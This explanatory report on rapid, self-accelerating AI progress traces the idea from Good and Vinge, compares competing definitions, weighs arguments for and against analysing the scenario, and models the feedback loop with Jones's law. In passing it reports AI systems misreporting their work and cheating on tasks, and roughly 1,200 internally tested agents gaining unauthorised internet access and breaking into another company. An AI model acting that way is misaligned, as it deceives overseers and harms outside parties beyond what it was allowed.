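# How to analyse and prepare for rapid, self-accelerating AI progress

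## What self-accelerating AI progress means

Self-accelerating AI progress is a scenario in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems do much of the research that produces better AI systems, so that each improvement brings the next one sooner. People develop AI systems by thinking up methods, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. If an AI system can do this research, a better system can do it better or faster, and may produce a system that is better still. Writers have called this prospect an "intelligence explosion", "recursive self-improvement" or "the Singularity", but they have not always used these terms in the same way.

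Self-accelerating AI progress is a feedback loop, in which what a system produces today becomes an input to what it produces tomorrow. Technology has many such loops. For example, better computer chips run better tools for designing chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who work at universities, policy institutes and AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, give this example in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They expect AI to take over more of the work than earlier tools have. Chip-design tools still need chip designers, but AI systems could replace the researchers themselves on a growing share of tasks. Each advance would then speed up a larger part of the research than the last one did.

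Progress can slow down even when AI systems do the research that improves them. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI systems take twelve months to double in research ability. If the better systems bring the next doubling in nine months and the one after that in under seven, progress accelerates. But researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, and if the remaining ones are hard enough, the next doubling may take sixteen months and the one after that twenty-one. Showing that AI can do research therefore doesn't show that progress will accelerate, though a good deal of writing on the subject assumes it will.

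### Good's argument and Vinge's Singularity

The idea is older than the technology. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, lists a 1951 prediction by Alan Turing that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and credits the British mathematician Irving John Good with describing the mechanism in 1959. Six years later Good gave it a name. The argument of Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, has four steps:

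1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He was hopeful about the prospect. He opens his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

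The fourth step is the weak one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) spells out the repetition that Good left implicit, in which each AI system creates a successor that is better than it at AI research. The first three steps don't establish how much better each machine is or how long it takes to build, so the gains could shrink with each machine until they were negligible. The argument needs another premise to rule this out, and the philosopher David Chalmers stated one in 2010. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) records it as the "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

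Whether anything like that would happen is an empirical question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper by nine economists, disputes Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. In its models, even complete automation of research may not lead to an explosion, either because new ideas become harder to find or because some input that AI cannot supply limits progress.

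Good's argument, however, starts with a machine that surpasses people at everything, which is more than a present-day version needs. A feedback loop in AI research requires only that machines be good at AI research, and it could begin while they still need human help with it.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, added the claim that existing models could not predict what would follow the creation of superhuman intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create such intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it could come from a single computer, a large network, a very close link between people and computers, or biological improvement of the brain. He reasoned that once an intelligence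 greater than ours drove progress, progress would be much faster and would include the creation of still greater intelligences at shorter and shorter intervals. He called the event "the Singularity", a point at which "our models must be discarded". He wrote that science-fiction writers had been the first to encounter this limit, an "opaque wall across the future" that even their most careful extrapolations could not get past.

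Vinge quotes the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who recalled that John von Neumann had already spoken in the 1950s of an approaching "singularity" in human history. Vinge thought, though, that von Neumann had ordinary technical progress in mind.

Vinge's claim does not follow from Good's. Progress could speed up greatly and remain fairly predictable in some respects, and a superhuman machine could be impossible to understand without ever building a successor. Vinge also offered little support for the wall. He admitted that he had "only analogies" for the period after the event, such as the gap between humans and animals. He was quite willing to make forecasts about the period before it. He expected machines to take over higher and higher levels of work. He also argued that if the Singularity were *not* coming, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate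 the increasingly complex design work behind it. Economists now make similar bottleneck arguments about AI research.

Later authors used the word "singularity" much more broadly. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* describes several meanings. The training organisation Singularity University uses the word for the disruption of single industries by fast-improving technology, while the inventor Ray Kurzweil uses it for a period he forecasts, in which technical change will irreversibly transform human life. According to Cunningham's survey, the economist William Nordhaus used it for the moment when economic growth passes 20 per cent a year. The rest of this report uses the word only when describing the work of authors who use it.

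### What goes into AI systems and AI research

A modern AI system is a very large mathematical function. Developers start with a function that does nothing useful, then use computers to adjust its internal numbers over many examples until it performs well. Its performance depends on algorithms, training compute and data.

Algorithms are the structure of the function and the procedure for adjusting it. Researchers measure progress in algorithms by algorithmic efficiency, which is how little computing power a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026, judged by how well a model predicts text. Training compute is the computing power used to adjust the function. The data once consisted mainly of text from the internet and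 demonstrations by human experts. Developers now add material generated by AI systems, along with mathematics and programming problems that a model can attempt repeatedly while a computer checks the answers.

AI research, which produces better algorithms, needs people, experimental compute and, increasingly, inference compute. People decide what to try and interpret the results. They test their ideas with experimental compute, which takes up most of the machines. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of the research group Epoch AI that OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research and development compute in 2024 on the final training of models, and the other 90 per cent on experiments. Inference compute is the computing power that runs finished models, such as when a chatbot answers a question. Inside an AI company, it also runs models that write code or plan experiments,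 work that employees would otherwise do.

Chan and colleagues made a rough calculation of how much research labour AI might supply. They estimate that OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about ten trillion tokens a day, where a token is a fragment of text about the size of a short word. On a set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies currently employ. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction.

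The figure depends on the large assumption that systems as good as expert researchers will cost about as much to run as today's systems do. It also counts only labour. Twenty million automated researchers would have to share one stock of chips for their experiments, and chips running the researchers could not run experiments at the same time. One of the main disputes about self-accelerating progress is whether so much thinking could make up for scarce experiments.

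### The software loop and the hardware loop

AI can contribute to its own improvement through software or through hardware, and the two routes differ greatly in speed.

In the software loop, AI systems find better algorithms, better training data or more efficient ways to run a model. The developer applies the improvement to the chips it already owns, which gives it more automated researchers, or more capable ones, to work on the next improvement. Chan and colleagues focus on this loop because a developer can put a better system to work almost immediately. This is most true of improvements that make a model more efficient to run. An improvement that requires training a new model from scratch takes longer to have an effect, since a large training run can last three months or more.

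In the hardware loop, AI systems may help to design a better chip (they already assist with some of that work), but a manufacturer then has to produce it in quantity, and builders have to put up data centres and connect them to power. This cycle typically takes years. In a related financial loop, more capable systems earn more revenue or attract more investment, which the company spends on chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI companies are already growing in this way, though they expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software loop.

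A rapid acceleration would therefore probably begin in software, and the central question is how far it could go through better software alone, on a fixed stock of chips. No chip can do unlimited work, so there must be a limit, but nobody knows where it is. Past progress may be a misleading guide, because developers improved their algorithms while their computing power was growing several-fold a year. Some of those improvements give large gains only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps much more when training compute is large than when it is small. If most good ideas are like that, software progress would weaken once the supply of chips stopped growing, and the slow hardware loop would then limit the overall pace.

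### Competing definitions

Vocabulary varies widely across three papers published in August and September 2026. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less.

Cunningham and colleagues reserve the same term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. For example, if the first doubling takes twelve months and each later one takes three-quarters as long as the one before, the total time is 12 + 9 + 6.75 + … months, which never exceeds 48, so unlimited doublings would fit into four years. No physical process could keep this up, and Ord, who calls such growth a singularity in the mathematical sense, is not sure that anyone in the field expects it to happen. He thinks the equations may describe part of the growth well and then stop applying. For practical purposes, Cunningham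 and colleagues use a more modest concept, self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the stock of computing hardware stay fixed.

Ord's main term is recursive self-improvement, which he uses for any degree of AI help with AI research, including cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. Other people use the term differently. According to a note from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy apply it to any feedback at all, while Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. A claim that recursive self-improvement has begun can therefore be true in Ord's sense and false in Favaro and Clark's. Two of the nine economists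 wrote the note, and they say this ambiguity is why they stopped using the phrase as a technical term.

The table applies the definitions to four imagined courses of events.

| Course of events | Recursive self-improvement (Ord) | Self-sustaining acceleration (Cunningham and colleagues) | Intelligence explosion (Chan and colleagues) | Intelligence explosion (Cunningham and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
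| AI tools make researchers a fifth more productive, and the gain stops there | Yes | No | No | No |
| With staff and hardware fixed, AI-driven progress speeds up by 3 per cent a year for a decade | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| With staff and hardware fixed, AI packs five years of progress into six months, then reaches a ceiling | Yes | Yes, until the ceiling | Yes | No |
| With staff and hardware fixed, every AI-driven doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, without end | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

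From here on, this report uses "intelligence explosion" as Chan and colleagues do, to mean years of advances in months or less, and "self-sustaining acceleration" as defined in the table. It uses "recursive self-improvement" only when stating what the cited author means by it. This definition of an intelligence explosion describes something that could actually happen, but it is vague. It depends on an agreed measure of a normal year of progress, and Chan and colleagues concede that they have no precise test for when an explosion has begun. It also doesn't specify what kind of progress accelerates. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, with AI systems improving fast at work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, and much more slowly at the messier tasks that make up most of the economy.

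### The position in September 2026

By September 2026 AI systems were writing most of the code at the companies that build them, according to Chan and colleagues, and the best systems could complete research tasks that take human experts hours or days. They also misreported their work, cheated on some tasks and failed at others, so people still had to step in. Published estimates do not show a self-sustaining acceleration. A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues puts the feedback below the strength this would require, though rising. Chan and colleagues conclude that the gains have not reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion but are probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so their conclusion adds little independent support. Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no direct evidence on the most important quantity, which is how much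 additional research a more capable AI system yields.

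## Whether such scenarios deserve serious analysis

There is little evidence on how strong the feedback is, but several authors think it would be a mistake to wait for more before analysing the scenario, because by the time firm evidence arrives, it may be too late to influence what happens. Their argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion being likely, so sceptics need to answer it too.

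### The argument from forfeited influence

The pieces of the argument come from different authors. Put together, they run as follows:

1. People can affect whether an intelligence explosion happens and how it turns out.
2. Most of their influence comes early, before AI progress has sped up very much.
3. If sceptics refuse to engage, they leave the decisions to people who believe in the scenario or are trying to bring it about.
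4. Analysis is cheap compared with the stakes, even after allowing for the chance that the scenario never occurs.
5. The scenario therefore deserves serious analysis, even from people who doubt it.

Chalmers argued in *The Singularity* (2010) that even a small chance of an intelligence explosion is reason to think about what forms it might take and whether people can steer it towards a good outcome. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but he put the chance of it before 2100 above one-half. His list of things that could prevent an explosion includes disasters, but also a lack of desire to build the machines and active efforts to stop them, which are matters of choice. He regretted that academics had mostly ignored the idea and left it to internet forums, popular books and independent workshops. That changed somewhat after his article, which drew 26 contributions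 to a symposium, and he later published a reply to them.

A year before Chalmers, Mike Treder of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies complained in *Singing the Singularity* (2009) about mockery of the subject, such as the nickname "Rapture of the Nerds". He wrote that such dismissals, deserved or not, draw attention away from useful speculation, and he advised people to learn about the possibility and look for ways to influence it. But he spent most of the essay attacking the enthusiasts, some of whom wanted to hasten the event, claimed that only they could make it "friendly", and implied that democratic politics and regulation would get in the way. If he was right about these people, the rest of society had a good reason not to leave the subject to them, though Treder doesn't draw that conclusion himself.

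In Transpolitica's *Denying the Singularity*, the futurist David Wood argues that enthusiasts make mistakes, such as hyping the singularity or being complacent about its risks, and that critics wrongly conclude they can ignore the idea altogether. He also suggests that many critics are in denial because they fear death or human extinction. This argument is much weaker, because neither side's motives are evidence of how fast AI will improve. Treder reports that some critics similarly dismiss the enthusiasts' belief as wish fulfilment.

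Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, reviewed *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about machines that far exceed human intelligence. Brundage thought the book had refuted the "null hypothesis", the view that the future risks of AI need no serious attention today. He argued that making highly intelligent systems safe might be hard enough to justify starting decades ahead, so newspaper writers missed the point when they tried to debunk the worry by citing the limits of the AI systems of the time. He did not think Bostrom had shown that a rapid intelligence explosion would happen, and he reported the doubts of several researchers, including the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, who suspected that growing complexity might one day stall AI research. Eleven years later, Chan and colleagues, including Bengio, wrote that preparing for an intelligence explosion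 should be an urgent priority.

Chan and colleagues argue that progress during an explosion would outpace normal policymaking, so governments must prepare in advance. Legal and institutional safeguards can take years to establish, and much of the evidence governments would need exists only inside AI companies. Some defences would also lag behind the threats. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while a vaccine has to be manufactured and given to each person.

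Companies are already making decisions about self-improving AI, and sceptics won't stop them by staying silent. Anthropic is one of the companies automating AI research, and its *When AI builds itself* describes AI systems that build their own successors as a possible source of enormous good that might also increase the risk of humans losing control. GV, an investment firm, reports in *Recursive Superintelligence* that it co-led a $650 million funding round for a start-up whose whole plan is to teach AI to improve itself.

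### An expected-value example

An expected value is the size of a benefit multiplied by the chance of getting it. The following numbers are invented, and money is a crude stand-in for what people would gain or lose. Suppose that:

- there is a 2 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion in the next twenty years;
- if one occurs, the difference between handling it well and handling it badly is worth $50 trillion, which is less than the world economy produces in a year;
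- a $100 million programme of analysis would reduce the chance of handling it badly by a tenth of a percentage point, say from 50 per cent to 49.9.

The expected benefit is 0.02 × 0.001 × $50 trillion, or $1 billion, which is ten times the cost. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Expected benefit of starting now | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $1 billion | Ten times the cost |
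| The chance of an explosion is 0.1 per cent | $50 million | Half the cost |
| Nothing anyone does affects the outcome | Zero | The money is wasted |
| Work begun after the acceleration starts would achieve 95 per cent as much | $50 million | Half the cost |
| Other people would do 95 per cent of the useful work anyway | $50 million | Half the cost |
| The analysis makes bad handling more likely by a tenth of a point | Minus $1 billion | Worse than doing nothing |

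With the other numbers fixed, the programme is worth its cost as long as the chance of an explosion is at least 0.2 per cent, so the conclusion holds even if an explosion is very unlikely. But it fails if any one premise is false. For example, if people could do nearly all the useful work later, they should wait, which would also save the money in the 98 per cent of cases where no explosion comes.

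The tenth of a percentage point is the least supported figure, because nobody has measured how much a programme of analysis improves the handling of an event that has never happened. Disputing it would be a stronger objection than arguing about whether the chance of an intelligence explosion is 2 per cent or 1 per cent.

The example also justifies only cheap measures. A measure that cost $100 billion, such as a long delay to useful AI products, would need a hundred times the benefit calculated here to break even. So someone can accept the case for analysis without accepting a case for slowing AI down.

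### Low probability and refusal to look

Examining the scenario and giving it a very low probability is different from refusing to examine it, though people may do nothing about it in either case.

In *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, a debate with the journalist George Dvorsky, the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam accepts that machines smarter than people are possible in principle but thinks they are much further away than enthusiasts believe. He doubts a sudden take-off because, for many computing problems, exponentially more computing power produces only steady progress. Yet he takes the risk of runaway technology seriously and suggests building resilience to it. He points out that cheap genetic sequencing, which people fear will help terrorists, also lets doctors identify new viruses quickly.

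Because Naam gave reasons, evidence can count for or against them. The same is true of anyone who thinks the scenario is unlikely because they believe AI systems cannot do research on their own. They now have to consider the figures that Chan and colleagues take from Anthropic, where the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. Anthropic is reporting on itself, and there may be good grounds for discounting its figures. But someone who never examined the question has no stated reasons to test against them.

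Nobody can examine every alarming idea, so some screening is fair. An idea deserves more attention if it has a definite mechanism, researchers can measure the quantities it depends on, and well-funded organisations are trying to make it happen. The idea of an intelligence explosion met only the first criterion when Good described it in 1965, but it meets all three in 2026.

### Unknowable futures and tiny probabilities

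If Vinge was right that existing models fail once superhuman intelligence appears, analysing what follows may seem pointless. Dvorsky reads the Singularity this way, as a "social event horizon", named after the boundary of a black hole, beyond which nobody can see. If the future were unknowable from today onwards, the first premise would fail, because nobody could tell which actions would help.

The objection doesn't extend that far, however, because most of the decisions at issue, such as what companies must report about their automated research and who may stop it, come before the horizon. It does rule out confident descriptions of society long after an explosion, and the older literature contains a fair amount of those. By the end of the debate, Dvorsky was ready to retire the word "Singularity" because it describes what people don't know.

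Expected-value reasoning has a well-known weakness, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging. A stranger threatens to destroy a trillion trillion lives unless you hand over your wallet. You think he is almost certainly lying, but however small the chance that he isn't, a large enough number of lives makes the expected loss outweigh your wallet, so by this reasoning you should hand it over. Critics suspect that arguments about an intelligence explosion work the same way, with human extinction in place of the stranger's threat.

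The example above avoids this by using a limited stake and a probability that isn't tiny, and its conclusion fails once the probability is low enough. But anyone who argues that a one-in-a-billion chance would be enough, because the whole future of humanity is at stake, is in the same position as the person handing over the wallet. At such odds, it is also hard to tell whether analysis is more likely to help or to do harm. Chalmers's phrase "even a small chance" leaves open how small the chance may be, so the probability still matters.

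### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues at length that such scenarios are improbable. He is willing to grant that machines may approach human intelligence, but he disputes that a long period of accelerating growth will then leave them orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. In one of Bostrom's models, machine intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Thorstad thinks a claim like this is initially so implausible that only very strong evidence could make it credible, and he gives four reasons to expect growth to slow down instead.

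Good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, but by the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive, and the industry kept up its pace only by spending far more. Thorstad argues that automated researchers would face the same difficulty, since the easy discoveries run out no matter who makes them.

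Bottlenecks are another reason to doubt that AI progress would accelerate so rapidly. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up and the remaining tenth cannot, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Chips also face physical limits, as the transistors in the best ones are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Intelligence also seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

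Thorstad also warns against extending a rapid trend indefinitely. A model from 1960, for example, implied that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by observing that a small difference in ability between Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they could design. Thorstad similarly objects that this is a single example from the earliest days of computing, when the easy ideas were still available.

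These points are strong objections to growth without limit, but much weaker ones to an intelligence explosion, meaning years of progress in months. If a bottleneck held AI research to a tenfold speed-up, researchers could still make five years of progress in six months. Thorstad concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only slightly beyond current knowledge. Chan and colleagues think the limited data suggest that diminishing returns would not prevent an explosion.

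His discussion of policy bears more directly on the forfeited-influence argument. He writes that if powerful AI is a distant prospect, later generations will be better informed and have more money to spend on the problem. Safety work on today's systems might also be useless for tomorrow's, just as work on the logic-based programs of earlier decades might be largely irrelevant to present-day AI. This is a good objection to the premise that most influence comes early, but it is weaker now than in 2009, when hardly anyone could have planned for language models. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI systems automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, which is too soon to leave the problem to another generation.

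### Present harms, hype and races

A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence complained that people dwell on radical long-term outcomes and overlook AI's other challenges. Thorstad quotes the complaint and suggests subjects with better evidence behind them, such as bias, transparency and labour-market disruption. He says belief in the singularity hypothesis has also done harm well beyond distraction, by helping to move charitable giving away from global health and development and towards preventing existential catastrophe.

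Treder had already answered the general complaint by insisting that relieving suffering today is as important as future technology. He objected to enthusiasts treating poverty and disease as problems that a superintelligence would soon solve. One can follow his advice and still study the scenario, because a few research teams cost very little next to the budgets for health or poverty relief. The large charitable donations are harder to justify, because they paid for much more than analysis and need a stronger argument than the one considered here. Eric Horvitz, who co-wrote the report that Thorstad quotes for the panel's complaint, has since co-written Chan and colleagues' paper.

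Talk of an explosion is also useful to companies that want investment. GV has a financial interest in calling self-improving AI "the next frontier", having just helped to put $650 million into it, and some of Chan's co-authors work for AI companies. Claims from interested parties need checking, which requires people outside the companies to study the subject. Claims about a particular rate of progress are much easier to test than claims about a "Singularity", a word Naam thought encouraged sloppy and even magical reasoning.

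The danger of a race is more serious, because it casts doubt on the assumption that analysis does no harm. Chan and colleagues write that a state might use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, which could tempt its rivals to strike first. A widely read analysis that made this prospect look certain might therefore make conflict more likely. The best reply is that the leading companies are already racing, so silence would remove the warnings without stopping the race. That reply is weaker for governments, some of which may not yet have thought about the matter. It seems wise, at least, for analysts to give their doubts as much prominence as their dramatic scenarios. Chan and colleagues do spend several paragraphs on why an explosion might not happen or might matter less than feared.

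### AI as normal technology

The most developed alternative comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they also count as "normal". They expect AI to have profound effects but reject the view of it as a coming superintelligence, and therefore also the idea that governments should plan around a sudden explosion in its capabilities.

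In slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the route from a laboratory result to a change in society into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies build it into products, such as a code editor. Individuals then learn to use the products, perhaps by making simple apps for themselves. Finally, organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, and Narayanan expects the effects of AI to unfold over decades. He compares this to the electrification of factories, where owners gained little from electric motors until they rearranged the whole factory around them.

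Several things slow the route down. Test scores exaggerate a model's usefulness because the tasks that are easiest to measure are least like complex professional work, as *Lab vs. Life* explains in an analysis of the essay. People are slow to trust AI where mistakes are dangerous, so Narayanan and Kapoor analyse highly consequential tasks separately from the rest. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their view that the speed of "human, organizational, and institutional change" limits how fast a technology spreads. Some institutions hardly change at all. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks.

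Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities advance rapidly, and they say that a breakthrough tomorrow should not make anyone more sceptical of their position. In 2025 they doubted that the field was anywhere near self-improving AI, but their main point is that the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI are mostly outside the AI system, so a system cannot remove them by improving its own design.

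Narayanan and Kapoor's policy follows from their view that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI. Governments can therefore act at many points between research and use, and need not worry so much about the speed of research. The essay's summary recommends reducing uncertainty and building resilience, the ability to absorb and recover from harms that nobody foresaw. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people can keep AI systems under control without first giving them the right goals. They see no use in writing scenarios for a more distant future. People at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about an industrial world, they argue, but could not have predicted electricity or computers. The team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, asked Narayanan and Kapoor what 2027 would look like, and they answered that it would be much like 2025.

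The argument is strongest on the economy. Chan and colleagues accept that even superhuman AI might not greatly accelerate technology, because experiments, supply chains and regulation all take time. Even if the argument is right, governments still have plenty to do now. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, notes that the argument does not apply to laws against present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation.

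Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest on AI research itself. In the software loop, an AI company has no customers to persuade and no outside institution to reform, so most of the four stages hardly apply. Some risks also arise before a product is launched. In the summer of 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company was testing internally on hacking tasks coordinated, obtained unauthorised internet access and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that this was a failure of control, and that they recommend better control. But a policy that concentrates on public deployment would not have covered this harm, because the system was still being tested.

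*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the group that wrote *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project, disputes much more of the position. It rejects six claims, including that adoption will be slow, that progress has strict speed limits and that governments can set aside a category of "speculative" risk. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true.

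Narayanan and Kapoor did examine the scenario, though. They gave their reasons for rejecting it, debated its supporters in public and began work on an early-warning system for AI agents that cross important thresholds of ability. They also admit that, if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong "wholesale than slightly wrong". Even a government that was 95 per cent sure of their view, and put the remaining 5 per cent on an intelligence explosion, would find the programme of analysis in the earlier example worth 25 times its cost.

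## Putting the feedback loop into equations

Analysts who take the scenario seriously usually begin by writing the feedback loop as an equation, which requires them to state how much better each AI system is at research than the last. Good's argument lacks this step, and some people still skip it. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) begins with a quotation from a writer who claims that once models can automate AI research, "that's enough". In the equations, automating AI research leads to a growth explosion only under certain conditions.

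Economists and computer scientists were treating the subject this way long before AI could do any research. Cunningham and colleagues cite the economist Robin Hanson's *Economics of the Singularity* (2008). Ord describes an older and little-known literature in which the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec, along with Kurzweil, wrote equations for machines that speed up their own improvement. He recommends a 2013 survey of these models by Anders Sandberg. Citing Sandberg, he also says that a model should at least fit some substantial stretch of AI progress better than an equally simple alternative, such as growth at a constant percentage rate.

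Equations can also show where people who use the same terms disagree. Kurzweil is closely associated with the Singularity, but he thought growth to infinity was unlikely because he could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. He preferred an equation in which growth keeps accelerating but never reaches infinity.

### Jones's law

Most recent models start from a law that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technology in general. Let A stand for the quality of AI software, for instance its algorithmic efficiency, and L for the amount of research labour. Apart from a constant that sets the units, the law is:

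rate of improvement in A = L^λ × A^(1−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, a company needs four times as many researchers to double the pace, because they duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating. Economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect.

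The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves, which Ord calls the fishing-out effect. It is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the rate of improvement into a percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = L^λ ÷ A^β

If β is 0, past progress doesn't affect the growth rate. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate unless the workforce grows enough, given λ, to offset this.

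So with a fixed workforce and any β above 0, growth must slow down. For example, with λ at 0.5 and β at 1, a company would have to quadruple its research staff every time A doubled to keep A growing at the same rate. The chip industry fits this pattern, as it has long struggled to keep up its pace by spending more on research. According to Ord, Jones attributed steady technological growth to population growth, since better technology supports more people, some of whom become researchers. That loop is slow because people take decades to raise and train.

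### Adding automated researchers

Software could supply its own researchers much faster. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and each doubling of A lets the same chips run twice as many of them. L is then a constant multiple of A, which we can write as kA. The standard result follows in three steps:

1. Put kA in place of L. The growth rate of A becomes (kA)^λ ÷ A^β.
2. Collect the powers of A. The growth rate is a constant times A^(λ−β).
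3. If λ is larger than β, this exponent is positive, so the growth rate rises as A rises.

Chan and colleagues define the returns to research effort, r, as λ ÷ β. If r is below 1, the growing difficulty of new ideas outweighs the additional labour, and progress slows. If r is 1, the two balance and A keeps growing at a constant percentage rate. If r is above 1, progress accelerates for as long as r stays there. All three cases assume full automation, so full automation alone is not enough to make progress accelerate.

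The parameter r also equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of the labour needed to sustain it. This follows from Jones's law, under which the growth rate of A stays constant when λ times the growth rate of labour equals β times the growth rate of A. If software improves by 30 per cent a year, and a company has to expand its research staff by 20 per cent a year to keep this up, then r is 1.5. If automated researchers took over, their number would grow by 30 per cent a year, which is more than the 20 per cent needed, so progress would speed up.

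This interpretation lets researchers estimate r from the period when people did the research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown.

The letter r means different things in different papers. Ord uses it for the whole exponent on A, 1 + λ − β. His r and Chan and colleagues' r both pass 1 when λ equals β, but they differ elsewhere. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, r is 2 for Chan and colleagues and 1.3 for Ord.

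### A tenfold pace in 17 months

In a worked example, Chan and colleagues average published estimates from three areas of AI research and get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before.

Chan and colleagues set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long algorithmic efficiency takes to double. The next three doublings take 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months. The growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after about eight and a half doublings, which they round up to nine. Nine doublings take about 17 months in total. Progress that takes a year at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

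The table compares their example with two invented cases that have the same first doubling and a β of 1.

| r | Length of each later doubling | Time for nine doublings | Pace afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (invented) | 15 per cent longer than the last | About 75 months | Less than a third of the starting pace |
| 1 (invented) | The same as the last | About 40 months | Unchanged |
| 1.39 (Chan and colleagues) | 76 per cent as long as the last | About 17 months | About 11 times the starting pace |

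An r below 1 rules out self-sustaining acceleration, but software could still improve a great deal. With r at 0.8, nine doublings, which would make software 512 times better, would take only a little over six years, if that much improvement is possible at all.

The example's λ of 1.40 is odd, because Jones's law normally limits λ to 1 or less to account for researchers getting in each other's way. At 1.40, doubling the workforce would make progress about 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with Chan and colleagues' warning that more researchers may duplicate each other's efforts. Lowering λ to 1 and leaving β at 1.01 would reduce r to 0.99, and the acceleration would disappear.

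That test is probably too harsh. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that, in a similar model, data determine the ratio of the exponents directly but the separate exponents only in combination. If r stays at 1.39 and λ is 1, β must be about 0.72, and the pace becomes ten times faster after about 23 months. Progress still accelerates, because that depends on the ratio of the exponents, but it takes half a year longer, because the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between them.

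In this example, Chan and colleagues assume that neither compute nor data holds research back and that r stays constant, although they accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. The starting pace may be too fast for a company with a fixed stock of chips, because it comes from a period when computing power was growing quickly. It could also be too slow, because the example leaves out the immediate speed-up that would follow, under the same law, from replacing thousands of human researchers with the equivalent of millions.

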